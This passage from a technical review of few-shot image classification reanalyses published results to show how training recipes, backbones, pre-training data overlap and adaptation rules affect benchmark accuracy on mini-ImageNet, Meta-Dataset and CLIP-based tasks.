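| tiered-ImageNet | 56.18 / 72.99 | 56.76 / 73.21 | 69.74 / 84.41 | 71.52 / 86.03 |
| CIFAR-FS | 62.7 / 78.7 | 63.8 / 79.5 | 71.5 / 86.0 | 73.9 / 86.9 |
| FC-100 | 39.6 / 53.5 | 40.3 / 54.1 | 42.6 / 59.1 | 44.6 / 60.9 |

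Distillation helps the larger network more. At one shot, it adds an average of 2.2 points with ResNet-12 and 0.8 with Conv-4, so a researcher who tested it only on Conv-4 might reasonably have dropped it.

### Checking the claim row by row

Tian and colleagues write that their Conv-4 model "outperforms other few-shot learning and/or meta learning models using the same network". Their mini-ImageNet table lists eight methods on a network with 64 filters in each of its four layers. The last row below adds FEAT, which is not in that table but has a Conv-4 score in Wang and colleagues' table.

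| Method on Conv-4 | 1-shot / 5-shot (%) | Lead of the simple baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MatchingNet | 43.56 / 55.31 | 11.69 / 16.25 |
| IMP (infinite mixture prototypes) | 49.2 / 64.7 | 6.05 / 6.86 |
| ProtoNet | 49.42 / 68.20 | 5.83 / 3.36 |
| TAML (task-agnostic meta-learning) | 51.77 / 66.05 | 3.48 / 5.51 |
| SAML (semantic alignment) | 52.22 / 66.49 | 3.03 / 5.07 |
| GCR (global class representations) | 53.21 / 72.34 | 2.04 / −0.78 |
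| KTN (knowledge transfer) | 54.61 / 71.21 | 0.64 / 0.35 |
| PARN (position-aware RelationNet) | 55.22 / 71.55 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| FEAT | 55.15 / 71.61 | 0.10 / −0.05 |

At one shot, the claim is true of every row, though the lead over PARN is 0.03 points and both scores have confidence intervals of more than half a point. At five shots, it is false because GCR scores higher both before and after distillation, though GCR's lead is within the margin of error. It is fairer to say that the simple baseline ties with the best specialised methods on Conv-4.

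Even the tie depends partly on choices made for this one benchmark. On mini-ImageNet, Tian and colleagues trained Conv-4 for 240 epochs, compared with 100 for ResNet-12. They also gave the logistic regression the base-class scores instead of the features, which they say improved accuracy by up to one point. Without that improvement, the baseline could easily fall behind PARN and FEAT. The competing methods also used their own training recipes, which were often older. With a newer recipe, Lee and colleagues got 53.47% from ProtoNet on Conv-4, which would cut the baseline's 1-shot lead over ProtoNet from 5.8 points to 1.8.

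The evidence for the simple baseline is stronger on ResNet-12. Without distillation, the baseline beats seven of the eight listed methods at one shot on mini-ImageNet and trails only MetaOptNet, by 0.6 points. At five shots it beats all eight, and its 1.0-point lead over MetaOptNet exceeds the sampling error. The baseline and MetaOptNet use the same wider ResNet-12, so network size cannot explain that lead.

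The results are similar on the other benchmarks. On CIFAR-FS, the undistilled baseline trails ProtoNet by 0.7 points and MetaOptNet by 1.1 at one shot, but beats every listed method at five shots. On tiered-ImageNet and FC-100, it leads in both settings. Distillation adds 2 or 3 points and puts the baseline first on all four benchmarks, but a specialised method could use distillation too, so this gain is not evidence for simple baselines.

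### SimpleShot and the length of a vector

Wang and colleagues removed even the logistic regression. Their nearest-class-mean baseline, called SimpleShot, uses ProtoNet's rule at test time but never trains on simulated episodes. On WRN-28-10, it did best at one shot after centring the feature vectors and scaling them to length 1:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\|x - \bar{x}\|}$$

where *x̄* is the average feature vector of all base-class images. Centring alone changes nothing, because it shifts all the vectors by the same amount and leaves the distances between them as they were. It matters once scaling follows. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) point in almost the same direction, so scaling leaves them close together. Subtract their mean, (10, 0), and they point in opposite directions.

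| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot / 5-shot (%) | Raw | Scaled | Centred and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4 | 33.17 / 63.25 | 48.08 / 66.49 | 49.69 / 66.92 |
| ResNet-10 | 54.45 / 76.98 | 57.85 / 78.73 | 60.85 / 78.40 |
| ResNet-18 | 56.06 / 78.63 | 60.16 / 79.94 | 62.85 / 80.02 |
| MobileNet | 55.70 / 77.46 | 59.43 / 78.00 | 61.30 / 78.37 |
| WRN-28-10 | 57.26 / 78.99 | 61.22 / 81.00 | 63.50 / 80.33 |
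| DenseNet-121 | 57.81 / 80.43 | 61.49 / 81.48 | 64.29 / 81.50 |

At one shot, centring and scaling the vectors adds 16.5 points on Conv-4 and 5.6 to 6.8 points on the other backbones, without changing any weights. The apparent gain from replacing Conv-4 with ResNet-10 therefore falls from 21.3 points with raw vectors to 11.2 with centred and scaled ones.

The 5-shot gains are much smaller, at 3.7 points on Conv-4 and about 1 on the rest. A likely reason is visible in the squared distance between a query vector *q* and a support vector *s*:

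$$\|q - s\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|s\|^2 - 2\,q^\top s$$

The term ‖*s*‖² does not depend on the query, so a support image with a short vector has the same advantage with every query image. Averaging five support vectors evens out the lengths, but with only one, the result depends on which image happens to be drawn.

Wang and colleagues also trained ProtoNet on Conv-4 and applied the same transformations afterwards. Its one-shot accuracy rose only from 49.56% to 50.12%, presumably because its training had already fitted the features to plain distances. Most of the apparent benefit of training on episodes came from the baseline's badly scaled features. With raw vectors, ProtoNet beats ordinary supervised training on Conv-4 by 16.4 points at one shot and 4.5 at five shots. Centring and scaling the vectors for both methods reduces those leads to 0.4 and 1.6 points.

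SimpleShot's headline result is the highest accuracy on mini-ImageNet for three of five kinds of network, but for two of the three, MobileNet and DenseNet, its table contains no other method. The third is residual networks of ordinary width, where SimpleShot beats the other methods listed, but the table omits MetaOptNet, which scores within 0.2 points of it at one shot. On Conv-4 and WRN-28-10, SimpleShot scores 5.5 and 1.6 points below FEAT at one shot.

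The nearest-neighbour rule has also performed well in other code. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-12 following the recipe of Tian and colleagues and compared two classifiers on the same scaled features. Logistic regression scored 61.61% at one shot and 78.80% at five, while the nearest-neighbour rule scored 60.64% and 78.85%. In 20-way 5-shot episodes, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 1.9 points higher.

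Tian and colleagues found the opposite at five shots, where raw nearest neighbours scored 8.4 points below logistic regression. They may have compared each query with individual support images instead of class means, which could explain the different result. The two methods are identical at one shot, where the two teams' raw nearest-neighbour scores differ by less than half a point.

### Four recipes for one small network

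Researchers still use small networks. Yang and colleagues reported Conv-4 results in December 2025, and *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* describes a new small convolutional network for ProtoNet, intended for devices with little memory. The full version was too big for the microcontrollers available, so the team had to compress it. Papers like these need a baseline on a small backbone, but the published baseline results vary widely.

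The table compares four simple baselines on mini-ImageNet with a Conv-4 backbone. "Baseline" is the linear classifier that Chen and colleagues trained on frozen features in their 2019 grid.

| | Baseline | Plain fine-tuning | SimpleShot | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot / 5-shot (%) | 42.11 / 62.53 | 49.43 / 66.42 | 49.69 / 66.92 | 55.25 / 71.56 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Gradient descent with momentum | Stochastic gradient descent | Gradient descent with momentum |
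| Passes through the base images | 400 | 120 | 90 | 240 |
| Images per update | 16 | 256 | 256 | 64 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Input to the classifier | Features | Base-class scores, scaled | Features, centred and scaled | Base-class scores |
| Classifier | New linear layer, 100 updates | Cosine classifier, then all weights fine-tuned | Nearest class mean | Logistic regression |

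The one-shot baseline scores span 13.1 points. ProtoNet's published 49.42% is 7.3 points above the lowest, within 0.01 points of another and 5.8 points below the highest. A comparison with published Conv-4 baselines could therefore suggest that training on episodes helps or that it doesn't, depending on which baseline is chosen.

Changing the backbone often has a smaller effect than changing the recipe. For Baseline, the best of the larger networks in the 2019 grid adds 10.3 points at one shot. Plain fine-tuning gains 8.3 points from Conv-4 to WRN-28-10, and logistic regression gains 6.8 from Conv-4 to ResNet-12. Only SimpleShot gains as much from a change of backbone as from a change of recipe, with 13.2 to 14.6 points on its three best backbones.

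The logistic-regression baseline on Conv-4 beats all 30 of the 1-shot mini-ImageNet scores in the grid, including those from 34-layer residual networks and those from images with seven times as many pixels. The highest of the 30 scores is 54.69%, for MAML on ResNet-10.

At five shots, the backbone matters more than the recipe. The recipes differ by 9.0 points, while three of the four baselines gain about 12 to 15 points with their best larger network. Baseline exceeds the 71.56% on Conv-4 with every residual network.

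Some of the 1-shot range has a known cause. Li and colleagues ran Baseline on Conv-4 with its original settings and again with the recipe they used for all methods, and they ran the logistic-regression baseline with that shared recipe too. The last step below goes from their code to the result of Tian and colleagues:

$$42.34 \xrightarrow{\;\text{shared recipe } +2.6\;} 44.90 \xrightarrow{\;\text{classifier } +3.1\;} 47.97 \xrightarrow{\;\text{original recipe } +7.3\;} 55.25$$

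The largest and least understood step is a 7.3-point difference between two teams' results for the same method on nominally the same network. Using base-class scores explains at most one point of it, and the extra copies of the support images explain perhaps half a point, judging by ResNet-12. Faulty code is an unlikely reason, because Li and colleagues came within a point of the published ResNet-12 results when they used the original settings. They did not repeat the Conv-4 run with those settings.

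With their lower score of 47.97%, the baseline trails RelationNet by 3.6 points on Conv-4 at one shot and leads ProtoNet by only 0.9. On ResNet-12, it leads RelationNet by 6.4 points and ProtoNet by 4.5. Changing the code therefore removes the tie for first place on Conv-4, but simple baselines still do well on ResNet-12.

Training length might explain the missing points, since Li and colleagues made only 100 passes through the data instead of 240. The evidence from the other benchmarks is mixed. On tiered-ImageNet, Tian and colleagues trained Conv-4 for only 60 passes, and plain fine-tuning by Dhillon and colleagues is ahead by 1.3 points at one shot. But on CIFAR-FS and FC-100, 90 passes were enough for logistic regression to lead by 3.0 and 4.1 points.

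More training is not enough to ensure higher accuracy. Baseline trains for 960,000 updates (400 passes over 38,400 base images in batches of 16), compared with 144,000 for logistic regression and 13,500 for SimpleShot, yet it scores lowest. Its optimiser settings may partly explain this, since changing them added 5.6 points on ResNet-12 in runs by Yinbo Chen and colleagues. Baseline also uses the final network, while SimpleShot stops training when accuracy on the validation classes peaks.

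The classifier is easier to test because swapping it requires no retraining. Chen and colleagues replaced Baseline's linear layer with a nearest-neighbour rule based on cosine similarity. Accuracy rose from 42.11% to 44.18% at one shot but fell from 62.53% to 56.68% at five, so which classifier is better depends on the number of labelled images.

Overlooking differences in training recipe can also lead to a wrong conclusion about a method. Dhillon and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning raised the one-shot accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 56.17% to 57.73%. Tian and colleagues compared the 57.73% with the 61.1% that their own frozen-feature baseline scored on the same architecture, and concluded that fine-tuning on a few images makes performance worse. But the two teams used different training recipes and classifiers, and those differences must account for the gap. Testing the effect of fine-tuning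 would require fine-tuning the network that scored 61.1%.

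## Larger networks, more training data and pre-trained models

When trained on the 64 base classes of mini-ImageNet, networks larger than ResNet-12 improve accuracy very little. Tian and colleagues got 61.1% with WRN-28-10 and 62.02% with ResNet-12, which has a third as many parameters. Pre-training on far more images raises 5-shot accuracy above 95%, but those images usually include the classes that the benchmark treats as new.

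### Bigger networks on 64 base classes

Three teams trained residual networks of several sizes on these classes. *Shot in the Dark* (Chen, Maji and Learned-Miller, 2021) used nearly the same baseline as Tian and colleagues. *Revisiting Metric Learning for Few-Shot Image Classification* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019) trained the backbone to place each image closer to another image of its own class than to five images of other classes, then classified by nearest neighbour. The table labels the three sets of runs by year.

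| Backbone (1-shot / 5-shot, %) | Parameters (millions) | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, narrower | 8 | – | – | 61.1 / 76.1 |
| ResNet-12, wider | 12 | – | 62.02 / 79.64 | 61.7 / 79.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 53.62 / 68.27 | – | – |
| ResNet-34 | 21 | 54.46 / 68.15 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 53.46 / 65.32 | 57.56 / 73.81 | 61.3 / 76.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 | – | 61.1 / – | 62.4 / 77.5 |
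| ResNet-101 | 44 | – | – | 62.7 / 77.6 |

In the 2021 runs, ResNet-101 has more than five times as many parameters as the narrower ResNet-12 and scores about 1.5 points higher. The wider ResNet-12, which also uses stronger regularisation and smaller input images, has the best 5-shot score. In the 2019 runs, 5-shot accuracy is 2.8 points lower with ResNet-50 than with ResNet-34. Xiaomeng Li and colleagues suspect that the larger network overfits the training tasks.

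Overfitting may also explain why ResNet-50 scored 4.5 points below ResNet-12 at one shot in the 2020 runs. But the same architecture scored 3.7 points higher a year later, so the training recipe probably accounts for some of the gap.

Parameter count is a poor guide to accuracy across architectures, too. Xiaomeng Li and colleagues also tried AlexNet and VGG-11, two older convolutional networks. In their usual form, these have about 60 and 130 million parameters, mostly in the last few layers. Both scored just under 45% at one shot, almost 9 points below ResNet-18.

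### What more training classes change

Adding training classes helped more than adding layers. Xiaomeng Li and colleagues kept ResNet-34 and their full method, which adds a learned comparison network, and trained on additional ImageNet classes that are not in the test set. With 64 extra classes, 1-shot accuracy rose from 58.30% to 61.12%, and with 128 it reached 65.60%. 5-shot accuracy rose by 5.4 points in total. The extra classes also added images, so the experiment does not separate the effect of more classes from the effect of more images.

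Larger networks seem to gain more from the same additional data. When Tian and colleagues added the validation classes to the training set, 1-shot accuracy rose by an average of 1.5 points on Conv-4 and 2.9 on ResNet-12 across their four benchmarks. The gains were largest on FC-100, at 3.6 and 6.9 points.

Zitian Chen and colleagues provide a stronger test because they repeated their runs on tiered-ImageNet, which has about twelve times as many base images as mini-ImageNet. They also trained the same networks without labels (self-supervision), here by learning to match two altered copies of one picture and tell them apart from thousands of other pictures. The table gives the gain from replacing the narrower ResNet-12 with ResNet-101.

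| Training on the base classes | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot / 5-shot | tiered-ImageNet, 1-shot / 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| With labels | +1.6 / +1.5 | +4.1 / +2.5 |
| Without labels | +0.6 / +0.7 | +10.0 / +8.0 |

Using a deeper network barely helps self-supervised training on the small dataset but adds 8 to 10 points on the large one. The two benchmarks also have different test classes, so the amount of data may not fully explain the difference.

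### Pre-training on a million images

Hu and colleagues went much further by starting from networks pre-trained on outside data. For most runs, this data was the standard ImageNet set of 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images. They then trained each network on simulated episodes with ProtoNet, using cosine distance. As an optional last step, they fine-tuned the whole network on the support set of each test episode.

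Their main pre-training method was DINO, which is self-supervised and trains a network to produce the same output for a large crop of an image and several small crops of it. They compared residual networks with vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them. Convolutional networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which transformers mostly have to learn from data.

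All rows below include episodic training. The mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS scores are for five shots, and the Meta-Dataset scores are averages over its ten collections.

| Backbone | Pre-training on ImageNet | mini-ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-FS (%) | Meta-Dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None | 73.7 | 70.2 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50 | None | 72.2 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| ViT-small | None | 49.1 | 59.8 | 52.8 |
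| ResNet-50 | DINO, no labels | 92.0 | 84.0 | 72.4 |
| ViT-small | DINO, no labels | 98.0 | 92.5 | 78.4 |
| ViT-base | DINO, no labels | 98.4 | 92.2 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 97.4 | 87.6 | 70.2 |
| ViT-small | With labels | 99.4 | 93.6 | 79.3 |

Network size has little effect when the architecture family and the data stay the same. Without pre-training, ResNet-50 scores slightly lower than ResNet-18 on all three benchmarks. With DINO pre-training, ViT-base and ViT-small differ by less than a point on every benchmark, although ViT-base has about four times as many parameters. The small difference on mini-ImageNet may be because there was hardly any room left for improvement, but Meta-Dataset had plenty.

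The effects of architecture and data are much harder to separate. ResNet-50 and ViT-small are similar in size, at roughly 26 and 22 million parameters. On mini-ImageNet, ViT-small scores 23.1 points lower than ResNet-50 without pre-training but 6.0 points higher with it. A researcher who had only the 64 base classes would therefore have chosen ResNet-50. Pre-training adds 19.8 points to ResNet-50 and 48.9 to ViT-small, so the interaction between architecture and pre-training is 29.1 points.

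The training recipe may exaggerate that interaction. Hu and colleagues trained all networks on one schedule, with a low learning rate and without strong augmentation or regularisation. These settings suit fine-tuning a pre-trained network but handicap a transformer trained from random weights. The ResNet-18 row may also come from different code. Its mini-ImageNet score matches ProtoNet's 73.68% in the 2019 grid, and its Meta-Dataset score matches a published ProtoNet result that Hu and colleagues quote elsewhere.

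The effect of pre-training data is easier to see when the network stays fixed at ViT-base. BEiT, which learns by reconstructing masked parts of images, used the larger ImageNet-21k collection for pre-training. It reached 82.8% on Meta-Dataset and 97.5% on CIFAR-FS, 3.6 and 5.3 points above DINO. Network size cannot explain these gains, but both the learning task and the images changed, so either could have contributed.

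Episodic training with ProtoNet still helps after pre-training, but the gain varies widely between benchmarks. For ViT-small with DINO, it adds 1.0 point on mini-ImageNet at five shots, 12.7 on CIFAR-FS and 11.0 on Meta-Dataset. The gain on mini-ImageNet is small because the pre-trained features already separate ImageNet classes well.

Fine-tuning on each episode helped most when the test images came from collections unlike the training images. With episodic training on ImageNet alone, it raised average accuracy on Meta-Dataset from 68.38% to 77.53%. With training on eight of the collections, it raised the average from 78.43% to 83.13%, but only because Hu and colleagues used five extra labelled tasks from each collection to choose a learning rate for it. A single fixed rate of 0.01 lowered the average to 76.09%.

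### A different order among the methods

Hu and colleagues also tried the pre-trained ViT-small with MetaOptNet and MetaQDA, two specialised methods developed and first tested on small residual networks. MetaQDA models each class as a Gaussian distribution and learns a prior for its parameters.

| DINO ViT-small, 1-shot / 5-shot (%) | mini-ImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean, no episodic training | 88.8 / 97.0 | 59.1 / 79.8 |
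| ProtoNet | 93.1 / 98.0 | 81.1 / 92.5 |
| MetaQDA | 92.0 / 97.0 | 77.2 / 90.1 |
| MetaOptNet | 92.2 / 97.8 | 70.2 / 84.1 |

ProtoNet now comes first in every column. With a ResNet-12 backbone in Lee and colleagues' code, MetaOptNet had beaten it by 3.4 points on one-shot mini-ImageNet. Hu and colleagues conclude that earlier findings about which method is better may need to be re-evaluated on stronger features.

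That seems right, but the table is weak evidence that ProtoNet is better in general. Its lead over MetaOptNet at five shots on mini-ImageNet is 0.2 points, too small to be meaningful. On CIFAR-FS the lead is 8 to 11 points, but MetaOptNet scores lower there with the pre-trained transformer than with ResNet-12, where it reached 72.8% and 85.0%. ProtoNet gained about 9 points at both shot counts from a similar change of backbone. Much better features are unlikely to make a linear classifier less accurate, so I think the training settings are a more likely cause.

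### When the pre-training images include the test classes

The 20 novel classes of mini-ImageNet are also ImageNet classes. A network trained on ImageNet with labels has therefore already learned to recognise them, and in each episode it only has to match five known categories to five new labels. DINO uses no labels, but its training images include pictures of the test classes, and probably the query images themselves.

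Zitian Chen and colleagues measured how much unlabelled images of the novel classes can raise accuracy. They trained ResNet-101 by self-supervision on the base images of mini-ImageNet, first alone and then with the images of the novel classes added. One-shot accuracy rose from 57.5% to 80.4% and five-shot accuracy from 77.2% to 92.8%, although the added images enlarged the training set by less than a third. By comparison, in the experiment by Xiaomeng Li and colleagues, which used labels and a different method, adding 128 classes that were absent from the test raised accuracy by 7.3 points.

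The added images did not improve the features for every dataset. The same self-supervised networks did worse on birds and on Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, than networks with ordinary supervised training on the base classes. Zitian Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from having data "from the test classes themselves".

Hu and colleagues accept that the overlap goes against the definition of few-shot learning used in meta-learning research, and that it would be a concern "if we were benchmarking a meta-learning algorithm". They argue that overlap is almost unavoidable at scale, that Meta-Dataset already contains some, and that researchers can still measure how quickly a system builds a classifier from a few labels. They also doubt that overlap explains their high scores, because ViT-base reached 98.1% on mini-ImageNet after CLIP pre-training on captioned photographs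 from outside ImageNet.

The CLIP result shows that the exact ImageNet pictures are unnecessary, but not that the classes were new, since a huge collection of captioned photographs will contain many of the same animals and objects, often with their names. The rest of the defence is reasonable for someone who wants a working classifier for common categories, and for that purpose 98% on mini-ImageNet is a real result. The score measures how well a system can pick out categories that its backbone has already learned to separate. It is much weaker evidence of how well the system would handle a category that no one had photographed before the backbone was trained.

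### Ten methods on one modern encoder

Recent work mostly adapts pre-trained backbones, which this literature calls encoders. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and it can classify an image "zero-shot" by comparing it with the class names. The usual benchmark covers 11 datasets and requires a system to choose among all of a dataset's classes at once, so scores on it are not comparable with those from 5-way episodes.

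Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, re-implemented ten earlier methods on identical frozen features. Their own method, TASP, is a logistic regression that also uses the class names. The reasoning behind it starts from an estimate of the centre of a class:

$$\hat m = \frac{n\,\bar x + \kappa\, t}{n+\kappa}$$

Here *x̄* is the mean of *n* labelled images, *t* is the vector of the class name, and κ is the number of images the name counts as. Bensaid and colleagues found that κ was about 4 for CLIP and 8 for PE-Core, a newer model of the same kind. With κ = 8, the name gets eight ninths of the weight at one shot but only a third at 16 shots. A method that fixes the balance between names and images will therefore be poorly suited to some shot counts.

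The next table shows TASP and six of the earlier methods on PE-Core-L, the large version of that encoder. Zero-shot classification with the same encoder scores 83.8%.

| Method on PE-Core-L features (%) | 1 shot | 4 shots | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASP | 87.1 | 89.4 | 91.4 |
| ProKeR | 85.2 | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| CLAP, original settings | 84.7 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| Tip-Adapter | 84.5 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
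| LP++ | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| Cross-modal linear probe | 81.0 | 87.3 | 90.7 |
| GDA | 68.9 | 88.5 | 90.2 |

At 16 shots, all seven methods are within 2.8 points of one another. The differences at one shot are larger, partly because Bensaid and colleagues chose one configuration per method for all datasets and shot counts. A single configuration works well for TASP, which automatically reduces the influence of the class names as images accumulate. GDA adds a statistical classifier to the zero-shot scores, and at one shot it falls 15 points below zero-shot classification alone. Giving the classifier less weight at one shot would have avoided most of that loss.

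Tuning also matters as much as the choice of method. CLAP pulls a linear classifier towards the class names. When Bensaid and colleagues chose the strength of that pull by the same rule as for TASP, a simplified version of CLAP scored 87.2%, 89.3% and 91.4%, all within 0.1 points of TASP.

They also compared TASP with CLIP-LoRA, which fine-tunes both encoders through small added matrices, on four different models.

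| 1 / 4 / 16 shots (%) | Image encoder (millions of parameters) | CLIP-LoRA | TASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86 | 73.1 / 77.2 / 83.1 | 71.1 / 76.5 / 81.4 |
| SigLIP | 93 | 79.1 / 81.8 / 85.9 | 78.1 / 82.0 / 85.4 |
| PE-Core | 94 | 83.3 / 83.8 / 87.4 | 82.7 / 85.4 / 88.0 |
| PE-Core-L | 317 | 88.3 / 88.8 / 91.4 | 87.1 / 89.4 / 91.4 |

Suppose a paper had compared TASP on PE-Core-L with CLIP-LoRA on CLIP at 16 shots. It would have reported a gain of 8.3 points, and all of it would have come from the encoder:

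$$83.1 \xrightarrow{\;\text{encoder } +8.3\;} 91.4 \xrightarrow{\;\text{method } 0.0\;} 91.4$$

Changing the method first would have lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, and changing the encoder would then have raised it by 10.0. The two orders gave very different results for Baseline and RelationNet in the 2019 grid, but here they lead to the same conclusion.

Parameter count explains only part of the encoder's effect. CLIP and PE-Core are almost the same size, yet TASP scores 11.6 points higher with PE-Core at one shot and 6.6 points higher at 16 shots. PE-Core-L has more than three times as many parameters as PE-Core and adds another 4.4 points at one shot and 3.4 at 16, but it also uses larger input images, which may account for some of the gain.

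Fine-tuning helps on CLIP at every shot count, but on PE-Core it leads only at one shot. Bensaid and colleagues think adaptation helps more when visual features are weaker. They ran CLIP-LoRA with the fixed settings from its original paper, which used CLIP, so better settings for PE-Core might restore some of fine-tuning's advantage.

Class names matter less as the number of labelled images grows. DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder used without a text component in these tests, scored 62.0% at one shot and 86.2% at 16 shots with a plain linear classifier. Adding its features to CLIP's raised TASP's score from 81.4% to 87.2% at 16 shots, but adding them to PE-Core-L's raised it by only 0.2 points.

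Even when every method uses the same encoder, the encoder's pre-training data may include the test classes. Bensaid and colleagues report that the makers of DINOv2 collected web images resembling the training images of nine of the 11 benchmark datasets, then removed near-copies of test images. The makers of DINOv3 used a similar procedure but did not list the source datasets or document any such removal. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses a shared encoder in ordinary episodes, giving ProtoNet and its competitors the same frozen ViT-small features. That encoder was trained with labels on both ImageNet-21k and ImageNet, so its training data may also overlap with the test classes.

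### CLIP with the test classes removed

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, studied how few-shot methods perform when CLIP lacks prior knowledge of the test classes. They could not retrain CLIP without those classes because its training data are not public. Instead, they used "unlearning", which alters a trained network so that it loses particular knowledge.

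Their procedure estimates how important each weight θ is for the target dataset, *F*ₜ, and for other datasets that CLIP should still handle, *F*ᵣ. If *F*ₜ is more than a set multiple of *F*ᵣ, the program shrinks the weight:

$$\theta \leftarrow \min\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_r}{F_t},\; 1\right)\theta$$

With λ = 1, a weight that is ten times as important for the target dataset shrinks to a tenth of its value. Zero-shot accuracy on the target classes fell to a few percent at most, while accuracy on unrelated datasets fell by about 3 points or less on average.

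Kravets and colleagues then ran 13 published methods on seven datasets with 1 to 16 shots. After unlearning, accuracy fell by about 55 percentage points on average. CoOp, which learns the wording around a class name, fell from 71.4% to 15.4%, and CLIP-LoRA from 74.9% to 19.2%. Some rankings also changed. TaskRes, which learns a correction to each class's text vector, ranked below CLIP-Adapter, MaPLe and KgCoOp on the original CLIP but above all three after unlearning.

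The 55-point drop does not isolate the accuracy that came from overlap, because unlearning can damage features that a network trained without the test classes would have learned from other images. All 13 methods also rely on the text encoder, which no longer gives useful vectors for the class names. A nearest-class-mean rule on the image features alone would show how much of the drop comes from the text encoder.

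Kravets and colleagues tested on a smaller scale whether unlearning a group of classes gives the same results as never training on it. They trained CLIP-style models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out all dogs, all birds or all vehicles, and compared them with models that had trained on everything and then unlearned the same group. Averaged over the 13 methods, few-shot accuracy was 6.7% with exclusion and 7.0% with unlearning. Scores this low leave little room for a difference, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are equivalent.

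The results differ most clearly for SEPRES, the paper's own method, which combines learned prompts with a correction like that of TaskRes. It was by far the most robust method in the main experiment, where its accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 56.4%. In the smaller check, it averaged 25.3% after unlearning but 15.7% when the classes had been excluded from training. At 16 shots, it reached 41.8% and 24.0% respectively. SEPRES may be recovering knowledge that unlearning suppressed but did not erase. The models with excluded classes were also somewhat less accurate on the remaining classes, which could explain part of the difference. Either way, 56.4% probably overestimates the accuracy of SEPRES on classes that CLIP had never seen.

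## What the method still contributes once the backbone is fixed

Methods still differ in accuracy when they share a backbone. In the largest study of the question, different ways of training the same ResNet-12 on mini-ImageNet gave 5-shot accuracies up to 13 points apart, a gap about as large as the gain from replacing Conv-4 with ResNet-12. The rule used to classify the query images mattered less than the training method on mini-ImageNet, but it mattered much more when the test images looked unlike the training images.

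### Twenty-five networks and eight rules

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treated how the backbone is trained and how it is adapted to an episode as separate choices, and combined 25 trained networks with eight adaptation methods. The networks range from a Conv-4 trained on the 64 base classes of mini-ImageNet to CLIP's ViT-base, trained on 400 million captioned images. The adaptation methods include nearest class mean, logistic regression, those used in MatchingNet and MetaOptNet, and fine-tuning the whole network. The main test used 2,000 5-way 5-shot episodes from each of the nine datasets in Meta-Dataset other than ImageNet.

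Luo and colleagues wanted to know whether the ranking of the rules depends on the network, and the ranking of the networks on the rule. By their definition, network *a* can rank below network *b* if, for every rule *i*,

$$A_{a,i} - c_{a,i} < A_{b,i} + c_{b,i}$$

where *A* is the average accuracy and *c* is half the width of its 95% confidence interval. In other words, *a* must never be clearly better than *b*. If all the networks fit into one such order, and all the rules into another, the two choices count as "uncorrelated". Luo and colleagues report that this is the case, so researchers can improve training and adaptation separately.

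Their main table mostly supports this. The rules rank in the same order for all 25 networks, with MatchingNet's rule at the bottom and fine-tuning at the top. However, the order of some networks changes with the rule. A ResNet-50 trained with ProtoNet on ImageNet scores 1.6 points higher than a ResNet-12 trained with FEAT on mini-ImageNet when both are fine-tuned, but 1.8 points lower when both use TSA, which adds small trainable modules to a frozen backbone. Each score has an interval of ±0.4, which is too small to explain either gap, so neither network ranks consistently below the other.

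In the tests on mini-ImageNet, the ranking of the rules also changes with how the backbone was trained. MetaOptNet's rule beats MatchingNet's by 2.3 points on an ordinarily trained Conv-4 but loses to it by 1.8 points on a Conv-4 trained with MAML. Luo and colleagues call training and the choice of rule "completely disentangled", which is too strong, but the reversals are few and small.

### How much training and adaptation each matter

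The next table shows the largest differences in accuracy, in points, among networks that Luo and colleagues tested after training on mini-ImageNet.

| What changes | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | Meta-Dataset, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method, with ResNet-12 and nearest class mean | 11.5 | 13.1 | 10.4 |
| Adaptation rule, with an ordinarily trained ResNet-12 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 11.6 |
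| Conv-4 to ResNet-12, with ordinary training and nearest class mean | 11.2 | 12.0 | 8.4 |

The first two rows compare the best and worst of seven to ten options, so a narrower selection would give smaller differences. They still show that the architecture doesn't explain everything, but not that specialised methods are better in general. With ResNet-12 and nearest class mean on mini-ImageNet, ordinary training beats ProtoNet's training by 2.6 points at one shot and 5.0 at five.

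The grid also helps to explain the gap between ProtoNet and MetaOptNet, because it includes both ways of training with both rules. These are the 5-shot scores on mini-ImageNet with ResNet-12:

| Training (accuracy, %) | Nearest class mean | MetaOptNet's rule |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 74.99 | 74.03 |
| MetaOptNet | 77.69 | 76.51 |

Switching from ProtoNet to MetaOptNet adds 1.5 points. The change in training adds 2.5 or 2.7 points and the change in classification rule subtracts 1.0 or 1.2, depending on which is made first. MetaOptNet's advantage here therefore comes from the features its training produces, and its own classifier is slightly less accurate on them than one based on class means. This fits the result on the pre-trained ViT-small, where ProtoNet outperformed MetaOptNet. However, Luo and colleagues normalised the features of every network before adaptation, which may not suit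 MetaOptNet's rule.

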